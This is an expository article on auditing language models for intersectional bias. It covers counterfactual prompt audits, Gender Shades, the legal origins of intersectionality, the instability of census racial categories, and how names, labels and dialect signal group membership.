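# Auditing language models for intersectional bias when group categories are socially constructed

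## What a fairness audit of a language model compares

A fairness audit of a language model systematically tests whether the model's outputs or internal representations differ between groups of people. Auditors group people by attributes such as gender, race, caste or age. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) found that the great majority of methods looked at one attribute at a time. Separate checks of race and gender can both miss bias against an intersectional group, meaning people who share particular values of two or more attributes, such as Black women. The categories are also socially constructed. Their boundaries come from social practice and institutions, so the same person's race may be classified differently in two countries, or even in two sets of records.

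### The parts of an audit

An auditor must first choose a model, a task, the groups to compare and an outcome to record. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen language models using paired résumés, a method economists had long used on human employers. The task was to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should get a phone interview. For each of about 6,000 real US job postings, the audit used four pairs of profiles matched on education, work history, age and gender. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The two prompts in such a pair are counterfactual prompts for each other, meaning that they differ only in the signal of group membership.

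The result of an audit is a difference between groups, with a margin of error. Here it was the gap in callback rates, in percentage points:

gap = 100 × [P(yes | White name) − P(yes | Black name)]

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in most of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs cancel out. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Every model in the panel from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while its successors showed no gender gap or favoured women. An audit result therefore applies to a particular model at a particular date. It also depends on which groups the auditor chose to report. Gao and colleagues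 crossed race with gender when they built their profiles, but they published separate gaps for race and gender.

A gap between groups is also hard to interpret without knowing how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites earlier work in which clinical systems changed their action on 2.5% to 23.7% of reruns of an unchanged prompt, depending on the model. Young and Matthews presented pain cases under eight patient identities, four races by two sexes, and compared each identity with a White man on the same case and with the same sampling seed, which fixes a model's random choices. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is good evidence of equal treatment in pain ratings,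 where the data ruled out differences of one point or more on a ten-point scale. The evidence is weaker for opioid prescriptions, because their first, smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The configuration mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

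### Unequal decisions and demeaning descriptions

Researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which a system unfairly distributes resources and opportunities such as pain relief and job interviews, from representational harm, in which it portrays a group in a denigrating or stereotyped way (*Aspirational Affordances of AI*, 2025). As an example of representational harm, Young and Matthews cite Zack and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patients when it generated clinical cases. No real patient goes without treatment in an invented case, but a medical student who studies many such cases may learn the stereotype.

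The two kinds of harm need different outcome measures, because decisions are easy to count, but someone has to say what makes a description demeaning. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does with words, such as stereotyping a group, from the effect on people, and they locate the harm in the effect. On that view, a count of stereotyping sentences measures the system's behaviour, and the auditor still has to argue that this behaviour hurts anyone.

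An audit can miss differences between groups if it measures the wrong outcome. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA on 30 requests for career advice, each made under eight identities. Both models answered every request, so an audit of refusals would have found no difference between identities. But the wording of the advice differed systematically between identities, and these differences varied by model. It is hard to tell how much this matters to a person seeking advice, because the study scored the wording only with automated measures, not human readers.

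### How intersectionality entered the subject

The concern with combinations came from employment law. In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis car plant, where the company dismissed the most recently hired workers first. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. The other women there worked in the room that produced seats and upholstery, and none of them was Black. General Motors hired 17 Black women for production in 1970 and 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. The layoffs of January 1974 included workers hired as early as May 1968, and therefore every Black woman on the production staff. These figures come from the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

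In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the plaintiffs sued as Black women. The trial judge, Wangelin, held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed, in part because the company had been hiring women for years, and the judge advised the plaintiffs to take their race claim to another suit already pending against General Motors. He also worried that combined claims would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Auditors who cross several attributes face the same growth in the number of groups. The appeals court did not fully accept his reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims because the Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled that a neutral seniority system was lawful even if it prolonged the effects of discrimination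 from before the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she traced the trial court's ruling to a "single-axis framework", in which disadvantage is considered one category at a time. Under this framework, white women's experience sets the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's for race discrimination, so the law protects Black women only as far as their experience resembles one or the other. Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where one car or several may hit a person standing in the middle, and the skid marks do not always show which. Black women may suffer what white women suffer, what Black men suffer, or both at once, but they sometimes suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Roy and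 colleagues give a simple example of this last kind: a ban on headscarves at work specifically affects Muslim women.

Even when courts recognize a group, its members may still be unable to prove discrimination, as another of Crenshaw's cases shows. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the courts would not let a Black woman represent all the company's female employees, and they limited her statistics to Black women they considered qualified. This left so few people that promoting two Black women would have brought the company up to the expected number of supervisors, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

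Computer scientists adopted only part of intersectionality. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that drew on intersectionality and found that most reduced it to measuring and equalising results across subgroups. The papers mostly left out the institutions that produce the inequality, which had been Crenshaw's subject. Comparing subgroups can establish that Black women fare worse, but explaining why requires other evidence.

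### Gender Shades

The first widely known audit by combination, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and they treated the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified in the spring of 2017.

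| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The Face++ column shows best what a single attribute can hide. The product failed on 34.5% of darker-skinned women and almost none of the darker-skinned men. The combined error rate for darker skin, 16.5%, hides this difference and suggests that the product does rather badly on all darker-skinned people. Across the three products, darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set and at least 61% of the errors.

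To check whether poorer photographs from some of the parliaments had produced the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the range of skin types was widest. Error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, since it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training photographs.

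These results come from face analysis products now more than nine years old, and they don't show how any language model behaves. The practice of breaking results down by combination of groups did carry over to language models. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to six current models, using multiple-choice questions that cross race with gender and race with socioeconomic status. Some of the gaps between subgroups were small, but the models' answers could still be unevenly distributed across the groups.

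The study's use of skin type carries over less well to language models. Buolamwini and Gebru classified people this way because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), which credits the study with helping to establish intersectional testing, makes the same observation about most of the groups that matter to fairness research. A written prompt has no skin tone to measure, so an auditor usually has to work with these unstable categories.

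### Embeddings and cosine similarity

All the audits so far compare what a system puts out. An auditor can also compare the numbers inside it. Language models represent a word, a name or a whole text by an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point or an arrow in space. Such lists usually run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented values, that

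- nurse = (3, 4)
- woman = (4, 3)
- man = (10, 0)

A first measure of how well two arrows agree is the dot product: multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add. For "nurse" and "woman" this gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and for "nurse" and "man" 3 × 10 + 4 × 0 = 30. "Man" seems the closer of the two, but only because its arrow is longer. By Pythagoras the three arrows have lengths 5, 5 and 10. Length can reflect things of no interest here, such as how often a word occurs, so it is usual to normalise the arrows, that is, to divide each by its own length. They become (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), all of length 1, and the dot products become 0.96 for "woman" and 0.60 for "man". These are the cosine similarities, the cosines of the angles between the arrows:

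cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When both arrows have length 1, the squared distance between their tips equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so a higher cosine means a shorter distance. In its simplest form, an association test checks whether differences between cosines, such as 0.96 − 0.60, persist across whole sets of words.

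Real embeddings can show such differences because of how they are trained. Word2vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013, adjusts the vectors to predict which words occur near which others. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", end up close together. If the training text uses "nurse" mostly alongside "she" and "her", training moves "nurse" towards "woman". It adjusts the vectors in the same way whether a pattern comes from grammar, the labour market or prejudice. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a result from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used word2vec to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" and got "homemaker". The step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker" was roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

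Word2vec has one fixed vector for each word, so Jordan the man and Jordan the country share a vector. Current language models also start with a fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), but then pass it through many layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. By the later layers, "Jordan" has one vector after "my brother" and another after "the border with". These vectors, called contextual embeddings, represent the word in its sentence more faithfully. To use them, however, the auditor has to choose which sentence to put a name in, which layer to take the vectors from, and how to combine the vectors when the model splits a rare name into several tokens. Each of these choices can change the cosine. With either kind of embedding, the auditor must also decide which groups to compare and which words or names will represent them.

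## Choosing the groups when racial categories have no fixed definition

Many audits of race take their groups from an official list, often the one the US government uses for its statistics. This saves the auditor from inventing categories and makes results easier to compare with figures on jobs or health. But an auditor who uses an official list also accepts other people's decisions about how to group people. Officials, courts and campaigners have changed the US list many times, and other countries use different categories.

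### What it means to call race socially constructed

People differ in ancestry and skin colour regardless of what governments do, but those differences do not determine how many races there are or where one ends and the next begins. To say that race is socially constructed is to say that people drew these boundaries through law, custom and conquest, and could have drawn them elsewhere.

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, recount two US Supreme Court cases from a time when the law barred Asian immigrants from becoming citizens. In 1922 the Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not "Caucasian". A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who came from Punjab. The Court accepted that Thind was Caucasian, and so met the test it had used to exclude Ozawa, but held that he was not white.

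Thind was denied citizenship because of a boundary that people had invented, and Hanna and colleagues make the general point that a constructed category can have real effects. Race is worth auditing because employers, officials and writers have treated people differently according to it, and language models learn from what those people wrote. Hanna and colleagues also warn that researchers who treat race as a natural trait tend to attribute a gap between groups to the people in them, when the cause may be how others treat those people.

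### How the categories change

Under the census rules that Benthall and Haynes describe, an American who lived from 1885 to 1935 and had one Black grandparent would have been classified as a "quadroon" in 1890, a "Negro" in 1900, a "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and a "Negro" again in 1930, although their ancestry had not changed. In 1960 the census began asking people to classify themselves, so even a label that stayed the same now recorded a person's own answer instead of an interviewer's judgement.

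Since 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, has set the racial categories for all federal agencies. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) and the latest version of that directive, OMB (2024).

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | One category | Two categories | Two categories |
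| Middle Eastern and North African people | White | White | Their own category |
| Hispanic or Latino people | Separate question on ethnicity | Separate question on ethnicity | One of seven equal categories |
| People of mixed origin | The one category that best fits how their community sees them | May choose several | May choose several |

OMB describes its categories as sociopolitical constructs with no biological or genetic basis. It changed them in 2024 partly because the old questions fit many people poorly. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone.

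The size of the new Middle Eastern or North African group depends on the definition. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) estimated it at 3.1 million people in 2024 using only reported ancestry, and 5.2 million when they also used birthplace, language, family relationships and race. It is also uncertain who belongs in the group. Members of the public asked OMB to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people, but in a 2015 Census Bureau test that offered a Middle Eastern category, most people who identified with those groups did not choose it. The standard now lists "Somali" as an example under "Black or African American".

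Changes in census questions can also look like changes in the population. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of the population. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026).

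The 2024 standard is formally in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it. They originally had until March 2029 to update existing data collections to meet it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported a six-month extension and said Trump administration officials were considering dropping the new categories. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Census Bureau returned to the 1997 categories for the next round of its large annual household survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026). In September the Census Bureau proposed leaving race and ethnicity out of the 2030 census. The proposal drew nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). So if an audit's categories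 are described only as "US census categories", readers cannot tell whether an Iranian American counts as White.

Brazil's main racial groups differ from those in the United States. Its census offers five answers for "colour or race": *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (Indigenous). In 2022 about 45% of Brazilians chose *parda*, which has no equivalent on a US form, and about 10% chose *preta*. Brazil's racial equality law counts both groups as Black. An auditor who translates "Black" as *preta* therefore studies about a tenth of the population instead of the more than half covered by the legal definition. Benthall and Haynes point out that people who migrate can also fall into an unfamiliar category. For example, a Latin American of European ancestry who moves to the United States becomes Hispanic.

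An audit built on the US list would omit caste, a system that has long ranked people in India by birth. The US standard's detailed category "Asian Indian" includes both Brahmins, who are at the top of the traditional hierarchy, and Dalits, whose communities others treated as untouchable. Indian law does make the distinction, because it reserves public jobs and university places for the "Scheduled Castes". But the official lists differ from state to state and cover only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a Dalit who converts to Christianity loses the status, even though neighbours and employers may still treat the convert as a Dalit. An auditor who adds caste, as some have done for language models in India, still has to choose between the legal category and the social one.

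### What a merged category can hide

Suppose that an AI tool screens 1,000 job applicants whom the employer's records list as White, and selects 580 of them, or 58%. Of these applicants, 100 are Middle Eastern. The tool selected 40 of them, or 40%, and 540 of the other 900, or 60%. The ratio of the two rates is

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The separate rates would therefore justify an investigation, but an auditor with only the merged category would never calculate them.

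The merged rate gives little warning because it is an average weighted by group size:

merged rate = 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60% = 58%

A 20-point gap for a tenth of the applicants moves the average by only 2 points. If the tool also selected 58% of Black applicants, the audit would show equal selection rates for Black and White applicants.

Splitting the category makes estimates less precise. With 100 Middle Eastern applicants, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 30 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 and the same rates, the interval would run from roughly −11 to 51 points, and the auditor could not rule out equal treatment.

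### Which measure of race suits which question

After choosing a list of groups, the auditor still has to decide what makes someone a member of each. A woman may call herself Black and tick "two or more races" on a form, while strangers assume she is Latina. Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who treats these three classifications as separate measurements, each suited to studying different outcomes. The last column of the table applies the scheme to AI systems.

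| Measure | How researchers record it | A suitable audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question, in the person's own words | Does a chatbot accept the terms people use for themselves? |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Does a health system serve the groups in official disease statistics equally well? |
| Observed race, from appearance | An observer's first impression | Does a camera system flag some groups more often? |
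| Observed race, from interaction | An observer's judgement after learning a surname or hearing an accent | Does a hiring tool reject some groups more often? |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Which users expect a system to discriminate against them? |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Does a face classifier make more errors on darker skin? |

Roth's original scheme also included ancestry. Hanna and colleagues left it out because geneticists and sociologists object to using "race" to mean genetic ancestry. The Pew researchers instead used self-reported family origin to estimate the Middle Eastern population. This suits questions about who belongs to a population, but a hiring tool can react to an applicant's ancestry only if something in the application suggests it.

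The choice of measure can change the result of an audit even when the tool's decisions stay the same. Suppose 50 of the 100 Middle Eastern applicants in the example have surnames that most readers would recognise as Middle Eastern. The tool selects 10 of these applicants and 30 of the other 50.

| How the auditor groups the 1,000 applicants | Middle Eastern | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
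| By the boxes they ticked | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.67 |
| By how their surnames read | 10 of 50 (20%) | 570 of 950 (60%) | 0.33 |

Both rows are correct. The first shows how people who consider themselves Middle Eastern fare with this tool, which helps in estimating the harm to the community. The second is closer to showing the cause, because it includes only applicants whom the tool could recognise as Middle Eastern. For most audits of language models, observed race from interaction is the closest match, since the model receives only written cues, such as names and dialect.

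Auditors often rely on racial labels without knowing how they were assigned. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly gave high risk scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants. ProPublica took the defendants' race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had classified people, he did not know. The defendants could have reported their own race, the office could have copied it from other state records, or an officer could have judged it by appearance. Hanna and colleagues also cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who found in Wisconsin that one person's race could differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

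The outcome under study may affect how people are classified. The sociologists Saperstein and Penner found that Americans who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to change to a lower-status racial category, and that people whose position improved tended to move the other way. If Saperstein and Penner are right, an employment gap between groups would partly reflect unemployed people moving between them. Benthall and Haynes note that other researchers attribute this result to measurement error, but they also cite a study from Hungary in which people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when in economic hardship. An auditor can reduce the problem by using a classification recorded before the decision under audit.

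Hanna and colleagues describe a study in which Howell and Emerson compared five ways to measure race in the United States. Each gave a different picture of inequality, but self-identification in five categories explained the most variation in income, housing and health. This supports using simple categories to describe inequality among Americans, but it doesn't show that they are the right measure of what a model reacts to in a prompt.

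### Whether to use racial categories at all

Benthall and Haynes argue that designers face a dilemma. A system that ignores race learns from data about an unequal society and reproduces the inequality, which nobody can detect without a record of people's race. COMPAS did not take race as an input, yet its errors differed by race. A system that uses racial categories can correct for such differences, but it entrenches categories that governments created to rank people. They write that "there is nothing fair about racial categories", even when the people using them mean well.

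Their third option is to look for segregation directly. Sociologists commonly measure residential segregation by the index of dissimilarity,

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. Suppose a city of two neighbourhoods has 100 white and 100 Black residents, and that 80 of the white and 20 of the Black residents live in the first. Then D = ½ (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for complete separation. But nobody can calculate D without first labelling every resident as white or Black.

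Benthall and Haynes propose to do without the labels:

1. Describe each resident by yes-or-no features of appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the features within each neighbourhood and normalise the totals.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of features on which the neighbourhoods differ most.
4. Score each resident on that combination, and split the residents into groups at a threshold.

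The resulting "race-like" groups then replace racial groups in an ordinary fairness check. The procedure is unsupervised, meaning it looks for patterns without labelled examples. A similar version uses pairs of people connected in a social network instead of neighbourhoods.

Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested the design, but a small invented example shows a weakness in it. The example has four neighbourhoods of equal size and only two features, low income and dark skin.

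| Neighbourhood | Low income | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 40% |
| D | 90% | 60% |

The neighbourhoods differ much more in income than in skin colour (the variances are 0.16 and 0.01), and the two features are uncorrelated. The first principal component is therefore income alone, and the method divides the city into richer and poorer residents. If income and skin colour are also unrelated within each neighbourhood, half of each group has dark skin. An employer who hires 60% of light-skinned applicants and 40% of dark-skinned ones will then hire 50% of the applicants from each group, and the audit will find no discrimination.

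The second component in this case is skin colour, so an auditor who checked several components would find the gap. But to choose which components to take seriously, the auditor needs the knowledge of race that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Benthall and Haynes suggest validating the components by collecting racial labels and checking how well the two match, which raises the same difficulty. They add that a mismatch might reveal a segregated group that no official list recognises. The method might have found the Middle Eastern applicants in the hiring example if they lived in separate neighbourhoods and the data included national origin.

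Hanna and colleagues agree with most of this account of the problem but oppose replacing the existing racial categories. They argue that people already sort each other by those categories, so replacing them leaves out what an auditor needs to measure. Groups inferred from housing may mean little in a study of courts or employment. People will also read race into the new groups, as customers of DNA testing companies do with genetic ancestry despite geneticists' warnings.

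These objections count against using the method to replace racial categories. They are weaker if an auditor uses it to look for groups missing from the official list and then checks each candidate against what is known about the society. Someone auditing a language model can apply the same idea without neighbourhood data, for example by clustering name embeddings.

### The case for keeping official categories

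Official categories let an auditor compare results with outside figures. To judge whether a hiring tool's applicants resemble the local workforce, the auditor needs a count of that workforce in the same categories. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, summarises the sociologist Paul Starr's argument that removing the race question would weaken many other statistics as well as the census. Birth, death and disease rates need population counts as their denominators, and most survey organisations check their samples against the census. Starr also opposes a plan to end the employer reports that record race and sex for about 50 million US workers.

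Lawyers also need the categories. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that it relies on census data to investigate complaints about voting rights, bring lawsuits and win them. A court may have no use for a "race-like" group that an algorithm has only recently inferred.

Companies that audit their own systems depend on official data too. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain that LinkedIn instead uses surname, location and tables from the 2010 census to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six groups. They argue that giving up on measuring race would leave important biases undetectable. But the 2010 census counted Middle Eastern people as White, so an audit based on its tables cannot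 reveal a gap like the one in the hiring example.

People with different political views oppose official racial categories. The Census Bureau's proposal for 2030, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), argues that the count should be "colorblind". The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank quoted by Talking Points Memo, calls the 2024 standard the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism" and objects that finer categories generate more grievances. Benthall and Haynes have very different aims, but they too worry that counting by race perpetuates racial divisions. They may be right about the long run, but in the short run a hiring tool that rejects Middle Eastern applicants will keep doing so whether or not anyone counts them.

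As a practical compromise, auditors can use detailed categories that combine into the official ones. OMB requires this of federal agencies, so an agency whose form offers "Lebanese" and "Iranian" must be able to combine them under "Middle Eastern or North African". An auditor with such data can report results for the official categories for comparison and then check for differences within them. A company that collects only the official categories cannot recover the detail later.

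### What the auditor should record

Auditors should report which list of racial categories they used, which version, and who assigned people to the categories. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording with every racial label who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. OMB distinguishes four ways to classify people: they report their own race, someone who knows them reports it, an agency copies it from existing records, or an observer judges by eye. Its standard also requires statistical agencies to disclose how they filled in missing answers. Auditors who write prompts about invented people should also explain which details were meant to signal race, and to whom.

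An audit report should state the place and date for which its categories make sense. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) give a good example in *We Don't Talk About That*, an audit of stories written by an English and a Swedish language model. For most of the audit they used pairs they considered comparable in both societies, such as Black and white. For a closer study of race in the Swedish model they added "arab", and explained that Swedes often speak of ethnicity when the underlying distinction is racial. They chose "arab" over "Muslim" to keep race separate from religion, which they examined on its own. Readers can see what the auditors chose and why, even if they disagree.

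The auditor's choice of whom to consult also matters, because members of a group may know of problems that don't show up in the totals. When OMB planned to merge the questions on race and Hispanic origin, some people feared that Afro-Latinos would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and disappear from the count of Black Americans. In a large test, the Census Bureau found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos between separate and combined questions. But in interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had chosen both categories at recruitment. An audit that relied on such a form would lose many members of an intersectional group. Few auditors can hold as many listening sessions as the 94 held for the federal revision, but even a handful of interviews could reveal this kind of problem.

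Finally, the auditor has to decide how to count people who fit several categories or none, preferably before seeing the results. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants who tick only "White", 90 of 200 who tick only "Black" (45%), and 33 of 50 who tick both (66%). If "Black" means those who ticked nothing else, the ratio to the White rate is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. If it means everyone who ticked "Black", the rate is 123 of 250, or 49.2%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, above the threshold. The auditor should report both figures or give the 50 mixed applicants their own row. People who leave the question blank or choose "other" also need a row. Under the 2020 census's two-question format, dropping them would have removed more than two-fifths of Hispanic respondents from any comparison by race.

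## Signalling a group to the model through names, labels and dialect

After choosing the groups, an auditor has to signal group membership in the prompt. The usual choices are a stated label, such as "a Black woman", a name that is common in the group, or a dialect that many of its members speak. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tried all three on the same requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In one request, the user reports unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. To signal that the user was a Black man, they added a memory note reading "User is a Black male" or "User name is Tyrone", or they placed a Black man's earlier conversation with a chatbot before the request. For dialect, they rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so it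 began "I done had unexplained weight loss".

| Signal | What a gap between groups measures | What else the signal carries | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The response to the category itself | An open mention of race, which may trigger training against discrimination | Few real users or applicants describe themselves this way |
| Name | The response to a cue found on most résumés and accounts | Class, age, religion, rarity | Many members of the group have names that outsiders share |
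| Dialect | The response to how some members write | Class, region, formality, sentence length | Many members don't write in the dialect, and some outsiders do |

Labels signal a group to the model more reliably than names or dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 recognised Black users in more than 99% of the prompts with a label. With names, the rate ranged from about 5% to 36%, depending on the model and the list of names. With African American Vernacular English (AAVE), it was 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 14.5% for Llama. If an audit finds no gap with names, the model may therefore have mostly failed to recognise the group. But a model's guesses don't fully show what affects its answers. OLMo 2, an open model, never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice.

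Labels and names can also give different results on the same decisions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that net bias fell in most models when names replaced labels. Net bias is the percentage of decisions that favoured a group minus the percentage that went against it. The study's use of names was limited because researchers have no established list of non-binary first names for some combinations of race and gender. An auditor studying those groups has to use a label or some other signal.

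### How records link names to race

To choose names, auditors use records in which people state their race, and calculate the share of a name's bearers in each category:

share = people with the name in the category / all people with the name

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) took the racial breakdown of each first name from the Florida voter register, which covers 27.4 million people and about 447,000 first names. By their figures, 88.0% of people named John are White and 73.4% of people named Jamal are Black.

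The share depends on who is in the records as well as on how people name their children. Suppose 6 in 10,000 Black people and 1 in 10,000 White people have a certain name. In a population that is 13.5% Black and 59.3% White, as in the 2021 census figures, Black people make up 58% of the bearers, if we ignore other groups:

(0.135 × 6) / (0.135 × 6 + 0.593 × 1) = 0.58

Shieh and colleagues considered a list based on mortgage applications, but only 4.2% of the people in it were Black and 82.3% were White. In that list, 23% of people with the same name would be Black, so an auditor who required a Black majority would drop the name.

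The choice of name list matters less for the most distinctive names. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from three lists. The lists had few names in common, but they changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99.

But very distinctive names often signal more than race. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that Germans associate "Kevin" with a lower social class, and that South Indian names often indicate caste. Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest an age. Some are rare, so the model has seen them less often in training. If every Black name in an audit is also rare and working-class, the auditor cannot attribute a gap between groups to race alone. Using many names per group helps only if these other properties vary within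 the group or match across groups.

Voter registers also lack some categories. Florida's has no Middle Eastern category, so Shieh and colleagues estimated Middle Eastern shares from the countries of people with Wikipedia biographies.

### A threshold or a range of shares

An auditor with a table of shares could count a name as Black if, say, at least 60% of its bearers are Black. The choice of cut-off can decide the result. Suppose that a model writes stories with equal numbers of dominant and subordinate characters, and that three names with a substantial Black share appear in them:

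| Name | Black share of bearers | Dominant characters | Subordinate characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 20 | 10 |
| B | 65% | 10 | 50 |
| C | 45% | 70 | 60 |

With a cut-off of 80%, only name A counts, and Black characters are half as common in the subordinate role as in the dominant one (10 / 20 = 0.5). Lowering the cut-off to 60% adds name B, which makes Black characters twice as common in the subordinate role (60 / 30 = 2). At 40%, the ratio is 1.2.

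Shieh and colleagues avoided choosing one cut-off. Between August and November 2023 they collected 500,000 short stories from five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts mentioned no race or gender, so here the names were part of the output. Some prompts asked for two characters of unequal standing, such as an American star student who mentors a struggling one. Their measure of how far a group is confined to the weaker role has four steps:

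1. Separate the characters by gender, using pronouns and titles.
2. For a threshold t, keep the names whose share in the racial group exceeds t.
3. Divide the frequency of these names among subordinate characters by their frequency among dominant ones.
4. Repeat for every whole percentage t from 1 to 100, and take the median of the ratios.

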